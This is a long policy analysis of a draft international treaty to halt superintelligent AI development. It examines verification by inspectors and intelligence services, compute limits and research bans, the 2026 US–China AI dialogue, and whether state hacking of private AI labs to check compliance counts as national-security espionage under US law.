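### Approval of training runs and bans on research

The draft would require much more from labs whose runs fall between the two thresholds. Before a run starts, the lab's government would have to report all the training code and data and the expected number of FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Either side could withhold approval without having to give a reason. An inspector could therefore delay a company that competes with firms in his own country.

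The draft gives this material some protection. The technical body's staff would examine it under supervision, the lab would log their access, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But the body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training, and for the finished model.

Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would undermine a fixed limit on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that once required 9 × 10²⁴. The draft also restricts training methods that could avoid monitored facilities, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications,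 such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

Verifiers would monitor people for this part of the treaty, because satellites cannot detect a new training method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The two countries would also place auditors in selected organisations, including some that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues want these checks to be as unobtrusive as possible, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative to current AI methods. To catch such a project early, inspectors would need to know which ideas the researchers were trying, and competitors would pay for that information.

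Some of the precedents the proposals cite for controlling dangerous research also involved acquiring it. Near the end of the Second World War, the British and American Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists and gathered information about their work, partly to keep both from the Soviet Union. Under Project Overcast, the United States then hired German rocket engineers.

### Intelligence services under Article X

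Article X makes the parties' own intelligence services a main source of evidence. The technical body would receive and combine their findings but would not run a spy service. Scher and colleagues see no need to require spying, because they think governments afraid of superintelligence would do it anyway. Each party would use its national technical means, the collection tools states already use to verify arms treaties, and would promise not to interfere with other parties' means or impede them by deliberate concealment. This language comes from arms control agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

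Article II lists "cyber" among the national technical means, along with satellite, aerial and signals capabilities. This may not settle the dispute over whether hacking counts, because the list ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities" and a lawyer could argue that "cyber" means observing networks from outside. The notes on Article X give satellite images and signals collection as examples but do not discuss breaking into a company. The article also protects only methods "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A government that regards hacking as a breach of sovereignty could therefore sign the treaty and still call an intrusion into one of its labs unlawful.

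If "cyber" does include break-ins, the promise not to interfere is hard to apply. A government can easily leave a foreign satellite alone, but leaving a foreign hacker alone would mean letting him stay in a company's network after the company had found him. A lab that encrypts its files also conceals them from verifiers, although it could say it was guarding against thieves and not deliberately obstructing the treaty. The institute also wants labs to improve their defences. Scher and Thiergart list protecting model weights from theft among the tasks that must start early, and an appendix to the draft treaty recommends stronger security for AI projects.

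Article XII would also let a party with credible evidence of a serious breach take "Protective Actions", including cyber operations to sabotage AI development and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres. An intruder's government could therefore claim the treaty's authority whether the intruder was copying files or preparing an attack.

Inspections could reduce the need for spying, but the draft gives the two main rivals a way to block them. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. If either suspected the other of hiding a project, it might have to rely on its own spies and on informants.

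The draft protects people who, in good faith, give the coalition or any party credible information about a violation. It cancels non-disclosure agreements that would stop them, and parties would offer them asylum. An engineer could therefore take a lab's internal documents straight to a foreign government, which would see everything in them, including material unrelated to the violation. The 2015 understanding would not apply because it covers only hacking.

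### Secrecy and the unfiltered feed

Article X also requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. Scher and colleagues cite similar rules at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Inspectors at suspected sites would have to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what is relevant to the agreement.

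Paragraph 4 of the same article requires the body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates" and forbids it to filter or withhold anything from them. The notes cite no precedent for this. Scher and colleagues justify it by arguing that neither country would trust the treaty unless it analysed the evidence for itself.

The two duties are compatible if the body must keep secrets from everyone except those two governments. That would do little to reassure a French lab, whose secrets could reach two foreign governments whose countries have competing companies. An American lab would face the same problem with China, and a Chinese lab with the United States. Supervised inspection would keep some files from reaching the body, but an inspector's notes on an unusual training method would still count as information the body had received.

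Model weights have slightly better protection. Under Article XIII, parties would get access to models they had not trained only if the owner agreed. But paragraph 4 would seem to require the technical body to pass on any checkpoint it held, and the draft does not state which clause prevails. Training code and data have no equivalent of Article XIII.

The unfiltered feed would also discourage intelligence services from contributing. The notes on Article IX recommend borrowing from the "third party rule", under which an agency that receives another's intelligence may not pass it on without permission. Paragraph 4 would override that rule. If British intelligence told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to tell China. Britain would probably tell the United States privately instead, and the body would be left with what companies and governments chose to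 declare.

No article forbids a government from giving its own companies what it learns through verification. Article VIII comes closest by banning the sharing of prohibited research, so a ministry could not pass a forbidden training method to a domestic company. It could still pass on permitted methods, training data or details of a rival's computing capacity. The purpose clause of the 2015 understanding would fill much of this gap, but neither the fifteen articles nor the notes on them mention the understanding.

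The draft gives government secrets more protection than commercial ones. Article VII allows lighter physical inspection of facilities that matter to national security, so foreign inspectors might see less of a military data centre than of a commercial one. According to the notes, data centres once used to train frontier models might need the closest monitoring.

The treaty would also make new training methods less valuable, because nobody could use them in a run above 10²² FLOP without approval. Since nobody could legally train a replacement for the strongest existing models, their weights would become more valuable, and a company without such a model would have more reason to want a stolen copy than it has now.

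Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the treaty. They accept both because they think the alternative may be human extinction. That reasoning is sound if the danger is as great as they believe, but the treaty would also need the signatures of less worried governments, which would give more weight to their companies' secrets.

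### A proposal that relies less on spying

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. It classes five as national technical means because a country can use them without the suspect's consent: satellite observation, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two use chips that report their own location or signal a forbidden use.

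None of the ten methods involves hacking a lab. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage only as a way to obtain data on a country's electricity grid, from which analysts could estimate how much computing a data centre was doing. The spying would target the grid's operator, and a rival AI company would gain little from the data. Wasil and colleagues do not mention the 2015 understanding when they discuss the methods, but they had little reason to.

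Wasil and colleagues admit that methods needing no consent are weak at finding violations in software, so for those they rely on inspections of AI developers, which could include interviews and code review. To protect trade secrets, they suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run was under way, but not enough to see exactly what the computers were working on. That level of access suits a limit on the size of training runs but not a ban on particular methods, because an inspector could not enforce the ban without seeing the method.

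To check a model without exposing it, Scher and Thiergart also propose testing it inside secure hardware that runs only code both governments have approved and shows neither side the other's data. But they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

### What a verifier and a competitor would each want

A verifier would want much of the same information from a lab as a competitor would if the treaty restricted research as well as computing, but not if it limited only computing.

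| Information | Use to a verifier | Use to a competitor | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | Shows whether a country has declared all its computing power | Shows how much a rival could train or sell | Small |
| Power use, heat and network traffic | May show whether chips are training a model | Hints that a new model is coming | Small |
| Length and total FLOP of a run | Shows whether it stayed under the limit | Suggests the size and cost of a rival's next model | Small |
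| Training methods | Show whether the lab used only approved ones | Show how to get a better model for the same money | Large |
| Training code and data | Show whether the declared run was the real one | Make it possible to repeat the run | Large |
| Model weights | Allow tests for dangerous abilities | Are the finished product | Large |
| Research plans and results | Show whether the lab is working on a banned subject | Show which ideas to copy and which to avoid | Almost complete |

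The first three rows would be enough to enforce a limit on computing if outside measurements could reliably identify training. Otherwise, inspectors would also need some code, and the overlap would grow.

Much of the information in those rows is available outside the lab. Chip makers know what they have sold, and electricity companies know how much power a site uses. But research plans are mostly on the lab's computers and in its employees' heads. A foreign government therefore has the least reason to enter a lab's network under a limit on computing and the most under a ban on research, where it also has the most to gain commercially.

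### US–China talks in late 2026

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they are not negotiating anything like the institute's treaty. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, in which they promised another exchange by or in November. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks concern the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

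Treasury Secretary Bessent described the aims of the US-China AI dialogue in a speech shortly before Trump's next meeting with Xi. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he wanted the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and promptly warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported the same aims, along with his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. The reported aims do not include verification or cover espionage.

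The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Because the promise is unwritten and concerns military decisions, it is of little use to anyone who wants to inspect a private lab.

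Technology disputes continued outside the dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. American officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, but the dialogue's published aims do not mention it.

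Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out a central inspection body. A ban has some support in Congress, but the administration conducts the talks with China. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

An appendix to the institute's draft outlines how two governments that distrust each other might work towards a treaty in stages. They would begin with joint declarations and voluntary transparency, then set up secure channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. Binding limits on training, and tests of ways to verify them, would come only in the third stage. The incident channel agreed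 in September resembles the early steps.

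## Whether intrusion into a private lab can stay on the national-security side

The draft treaty would rely on each government's spies to find violations, but its wording doesn't make clear whether they may break into a private lab. Suppose two rival countries have signed a similar treaty that limits any training run to 10²⁴ FLOP and lists approved training methods. One country suspects a lab in the other of cheating, the lab's home state vetoes an inspection, and the first country's intelligence service breaks in, honestly intending to check compliance.

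*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, lists intelligence work, including cyber intelligence, among six ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. The others are security features built into chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. A state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but the paper describes this approach as more adversarial than the others and harder for third parties to verify.

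The table lists four hypothetical intrusions, from least to most invasive. All four have the same purpose, so any difference between them must come from the material, who receives it and the effect on competition.

| Intrusion | What it takes | Who has to examine it | Gain to a rival company if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a data centre's power records | Electricity use over time | An energy analyst | Slight |
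| Reading a lab's job logs | The size, length and timing of each computing job | Anyone who can multiply | Modest |
| Reading a lab's code to look for banned methods | The way the lab trains its models | Specialists in AI training | Large |
| Copying a lab's weights to test them | The finished model | Specialists with enough chips to run it | Very large |

### Power records and job logs

Wasil and colleagues think analysts could estimate a data centre's FLOP from its energy use, though the estimate may reveal only large violations of a FLOP limit. If 4,000 chips and their cooling drew 4 megawatts, for example, 30 days of records would show about 2.9 million kilowatt-hours. An analyst could work out that the site was able to exceed the limit, but not whether its chips had trained a model or answered customers' questions. The lab could also disguise its consumption, for instance by putting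 the data centre inside a power plant.

A rival company would gain almost nothing from these records. But the electricity company may hold them, and a government that finds a foreign intelligence service in the electricity company's network will think first of sabotage. This intrusion could therefore alarm the home state the most, even though it does the least commercial harm.

A job log lists the tasks that a lab has run on its chips, with the number of chips, the time each task took and how hard the chips worked. Suppose that the log shows one training job on 4,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. The job ran for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. It used 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is:

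4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run used about four times the permitted amount of computation and crossed the limit on its eighth day. Even a large error in the log would not change the finding, because the run would have been legal only if the chips had operated at less than 10 per cent of capacity. The lab could not lower the total by using less precise arithmetic, because the draft by Scher and colleagues uses the higher of two operation counts. The intruders have strong evidence of a violation and have taken no code or weights.

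The intruders would have more trouble if the lab had split the job among several sites. With 800 chips at each of five sites, every site's log would record about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the limit. They would need logs from at least two sites and evidence that the jobs belonged to the same run. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could combine clusters of around 5,000 chips this way for a large run.

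A lab could also keep a false log. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a register of what their chips do and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the example, the 4,000 chips supply 2.88 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000. The stolen log would be most useful when compared with such a register. If the register showed a month of answering customers' questions and the log showed one long training job, the lab would have to explain the discrepancy.

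Job logs are probably "confidential business information" under the 2015 pledge, and a competitor could use them to guess the size and timing of the lab's next model. But the intelligence service needs only a few numbers for each job and can multiply them without expert help. Of the four intrusions, this one has the strongest claim to be national-security espionage, because it can establish a serious violation while yielding little that anyone could misuse.

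### Code and weights

Arithmetic can't show whether a lab is complying with a ban on training methods. The draft lets larger runs use only approved methods, and to check this, someone has to read how the lab trains its models or ask an engineer who knows. Either way, the checker learns the lab's trade secrets, because those secrets are the evidence of a violation. With the job log, the evidence was separate from the lab's valuable secrets.

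Checking the code may also mean reading all of it. An intruder who finds an unapproved method early can stop, because one is enough to show a violation. But the intruder has to read everything that affects training to conclude that a lab has obeyed, so an innocent lab would lose more secrets than a guilty one.

The most valuable discoveries would also be the most likely violations, because the draft restricts the methods that would improve AI the most. An intelligence service that found such a method might have something that no company but the lab itself had. It would need specialists to recognise the method, and the people best able to do that are those who invent training methods for a living. The service would have to hire them from AI companies or consult them while they worked there, and they might later go back to work on competing models.

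Weights raise a different problem, because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading them. The service would have to test the model. If the lab sells access, the service can often do this by opening an account like any other customer. Copying all the weights and running the model on its own chips would add something only if the lab had not released the model, or if the model's safeguards hid abilities that the service wanted to measure.

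Once the service had the weights, it could use the model for other work or hand it to a domestic company. If the model was as dangerous as the service feared, a second government would control a copy, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. The draft lets the treaty's technical body ask for copies of any model trained in a monitored run, including the finished one. Unless the lab had hidden the run, the service could not easily claim that it had to steal the weights. Even if its purpose were honest, the service would be taking the same thing as someone stealing a finished product, and the lab would risk the same loss.

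### Reasons to count it as national-security espionage

The 2015 pledge forbids theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage. A state that breaks into a private lab to check compliance with a treaty has a different aim, so the pledge would not forbid the intrusion. This would hold even if the state copied model weights, because the pledge has no separate rule for especially valuable secrets. The United States took a similar view of its own conduct when the NSA copied Huawei's source code.

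American rules would probably still allow intrusion into a private lab that broke a treaty against dangerous AI. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence, which Station HYPO reproduces, lists among its objectives assessing foreign organisations that pose "a current or potential threat" to the United States or its allies. Such a lab would fit that description even if no government controlled it.

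The intruders would also have a better justification than the United States had for spying on foreign bidders over bribery. American officials decided which practices were unfair and which companies to watch, whereas the lab's own government would have accepted the treaty's rules in advance. The effect on competition would also differ, because once a state had exposed an illegal training run, no rival could lawfully carry it out instead. The lab's competitors would still benefit from not facing a stronger model, but the treaty already entitled them to that.

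The intelligence service could also plead necessity. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress, while intelligence agencies already exist. They also distinguish between checking declared computing and finding undeclared computing. At a hidden data centre, inspectors have no register to examine and nobody to interview, so a break-in may be the only way to learn what the chips are doing. The plea would be much weaker at a declared site that already admitted inspectors, and it would weaken everywhere as the checks improved.

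### Reasons to doubt it

Nobody outside the intelligence service can confirm an intrusion's purpose. The lab would find the same traces whether the intruder was checking compliance with a treaty or stealing for a rival, so it would have to plan for theft. It might spend months rebuilding its systems or abandon a project it believed a competitor had copied, even if the intruder had only been checking compliance.

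A treaty banning certain training methods would also make it easier for states to lie about why they steal training code. Today they have no respectable explanation. Under a ban, a state could claim to be looking for violations, and an honest verifier would need the same files. The ban would thus weaken the 2015 pledge for the secrets that matter most to AI companies, even if most states spied only to check compliance.

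Even an honest intelligence service might help its own country's industry. The state that checks a foreign lab may also fund that lab's rivals, own shares in them or buy their models. If an official learned from the lab's files that an expensive method had failed, he could steer public money away from that method, and a rule against passing stolen files to companies would not prevent it. The United States did something similar in Brazil, when it used intelligence about a French bidder's financing to improve the American terms.

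The service also cannot make its analysts forget what they read, even if it deletes the files. This matters most if the treaty ends. Scher and colleagues think that a halt to AI development might have to last for decades, but they accept that their agreement could fail. If it did, a state that had spent years reading its rivals' methods to enforce the treaty could use them all at once to compete.

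These objections only slightly weaken the claim that reading power records or job logs is national-security espionage, because a dishonest intelligence service would gain little from such records. The wording of the pledge still supports an intruder who makes the same claim about code and weights, but other governments would have no reason to believe it unless restrictions on the service made it credible.

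### Safeguards

A government that wanted to be believed could accept restrictions in advance. The table matches five of them to the four questions.

| Safeguard | Questions it helps to answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The collecting agency may have no contact with AI developers | Who receives the material | Purpose; what the intrusion takes; effect on competition if officials use the findings |
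| Limits on what the agency copies and keeps | What the intrusion takes; effect on competition | Purpose; who receives whatever the agency keeps |
| The agency reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" | Who receives the material; effect on competition | Purpose; what the agency's own staff take and remember |
| Outside audit | Who receives the material; purpose, in part | What the intrusion takes; effect on competition |
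| Treaty wording that defines permitted collection | What the intrusion takes; purpose, by inference | Who receives the material; effect on competition |

A ban on contact with developers would be easy to keep in the job-log case, because the agency would not need their help. It would be hard to keep if the agency had to understand training code. The agency could employ its own specialists and forbid them to work for an AI company for some years after leaving, but such people are scarce, and many would refuse those terms. The ban would also not cover the ministers who receive the agency's reports, and they may be responsible for industrial policy as well as security.

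Limits on copying and keeping trade secrets could be modeled on the rules for personal data. Biden's order restricts how long American agencies may keep personal information and to whom they may pass it, and requires them to delete it when that period ends. Those rules have no equivalent for trade secrets, so an agency could keep a foreign lab's code for decades without breaking the deletion rule. The order does require agencies to tailor all signals intelligence as closely as feasible, but they must weigh that collection against privacy and civil liberties, not against a company's commercial losses.

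A stricter version that limited copying would suit the job logs, because the agency could record the few numbers it needed and discard the rest. For weights, it could require deletion after the test, though no outsider could confirm that the agency had destroyed every copy. It would help least with code, since an analyst who reads a method on a screen has already learned it.

Arms control offers a precedent for reporting only whether a lab has complied. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and scan vehicles as they left, but could not enter the vehicles or the plants. They could learn whether a truck might be carrying a missile without learning what else the factory made. An intelligence service that told its government only "compliant" or "not compliant" would give officials little that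 a company could use.

If the service finds that the lab is not compliant, the home state would deny it and could veto an inspection again. The service would need evidence to persuade anyone. If the lab exceeded a limit on computing, the service could publish the multiplication and perhaps a page of the log. If the lab used a banned method, the service would have to explain the method to other governments, which would spread what the treaty was meant to contain. Other governments would also struggle to check secretly obtained evidence, and the home state could call it a forgery.

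An auditor could check who had opened the stolen files and whether any of the files had left the intelligence service. The lab would want an auditor from outside the intruder's government, but the service would be very reluctant to show an outsider how it had got in. Baker and colleagues suggest that where verification tools can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. States could apply the same idea to stored material, so that the service could not open its copy of a lab's code without a neutral body's consent. But the service would first have to tell that body about the copy, and might expect the lab to find out.

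Treaty wording would probably help most, because it could define a violation by what an intruder took instead of why, and investigators can often find out what was taken. The parties could agree that power data, chip counts and the totals in job logs are fair targets, and that code, training data and weights are not. They could also add the purpose clause of the 2015 understanding, so that a state would also break the treaty if it used permitted material to help its companies.

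The two governments could go further and make break-ins unnecessary. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Labs could likewise send totals of their computing jobs to the other side, leaving spies to look for undeclared sites. A new treaty could also require a state that suspected a violation to ask about it before intruding. Scher and colleagues would give the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, though five days is long enough for it to alter logs.

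Putting labs' code off limits to spies would make a ban on training methods harder to enforce. The ban would depend on inspections, informants and interviews, and either leading power could block the inspections. A treaty that limited only computing could protect labs' code from spies and still give each side a reasonable chance of catching the other's violations. If the treaty also banned methods, the parties would have to accept either weaker enforcement or the theft of trade secrets.

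### How the lab's home state would respond

If the lab were American, U.S. criminal law would take little account of the intruder's motive. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, which does not mention competition, a person commits the offence by knowingly copying a trade secret without authorisation, "intending or knowing" that this will benefit a foreign government. The benefit can be strategic or tactical as well as economic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), and prosecutors do not have to prove that the thief meant to injure the owner. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for California and other western states, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, also begins with the benefit to a foreign government.

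The intruder's best defence under the 2015 pledge would therefore help to convict him of economic espionage in the United States. An officer who said he had copied an American lab's code only to inform his government about a treaty would be admitting that he meant to benefit that government. Ordinary trade secret theft fits less well because it requires intent to turn the secret to somebody's economic benefit. He is more likely to have committed economic espionage, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, than trade secret theft, which carries a maximum of 10.

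Prosecutors would also find intent easier to prove than in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, because an intelligence officer on duty plainly works for his government. If the officer passed the code to a company in his own country, the company's position would be less clear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived note for prosecutors, explains that a company counts as a foreign government's instrument only if the government in practice directs its activities, and that majority state ownership is not enough. A company that the government does not direct could still be charged with ordinary trade secret theft.

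The law would distinguish among the four intrusions. Weights and training code are trade secrets if the lab takes reasonable steps to protect them, and job logs probably are too, since a competitor could profit from them. Power records are doubtful, especially if anyone could get similar figures from the electricity company. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act outlaws intrusions for espionage, so even the mildest intrusion could lead to charges.

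The trade-secret provisions exempt "otherwise lawful activity" only by American government bodies. If the NSA lawfully read a Chinese lab's code to check a treaty, it would not break this law, but a Chinese agency that did the same to an American lab would. A treaty might require Congress to change this. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention domestically, and it could pass another to protect treaty verifiers. Congress might well protect inspectors whose names and tasks it knew, but it is hard to imagine it giving immunity to foreign hackers.

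Informants would also need a change in the law. The U.S. Code protects people who, under certain conditions, disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer. An engineer who took the same evidence to a foreign government, as the draft treaty invites informants to do, would not have that protection.

The American government would still have some discretion, because prosecutors need approval from senior Justice Department officials to bring economic espionage charges. An administration that valued the treaty could decline to prosecute and treat the break-in as the government treated the theft of its personnel records. The law applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime takes place in the United States, so it might not cover an intrusion into an American lab's data centre in another country.

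How the home state used that discretion would depend partly on whether the lab had been cheating. A government that had known nothing of an illegal run might stop it quietly and protest in private. Germany had reason to worry about its companies' trade with Iran in 1997, but it still told the CIA that an operation at its economics ministry was unwelcome. A government that had been hiding the run would have a strong reason to talk about the break-in instead, and it could quote the 2015 pledge. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept the intruder's explanation in public. In 2026 American officials called the copying of AI models' answers both theft and a security threat, and they would probably object at least as strongly to the theft of weights. China has long objected to unauthorised entry itself, whatever its purpose.

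The worst outcome would follow if the lab turned out to be complying with the treaty. The home state would have lost a company's secrets, and its only gain would be that its rival privately knew it was complying. It might sanction the intruders, obstruct the next inspection or leave the agreement. It could also break into the other country's labs with the same justification. Because both intelligence services would be looking for banned methods, each country would end up with the other's training code.
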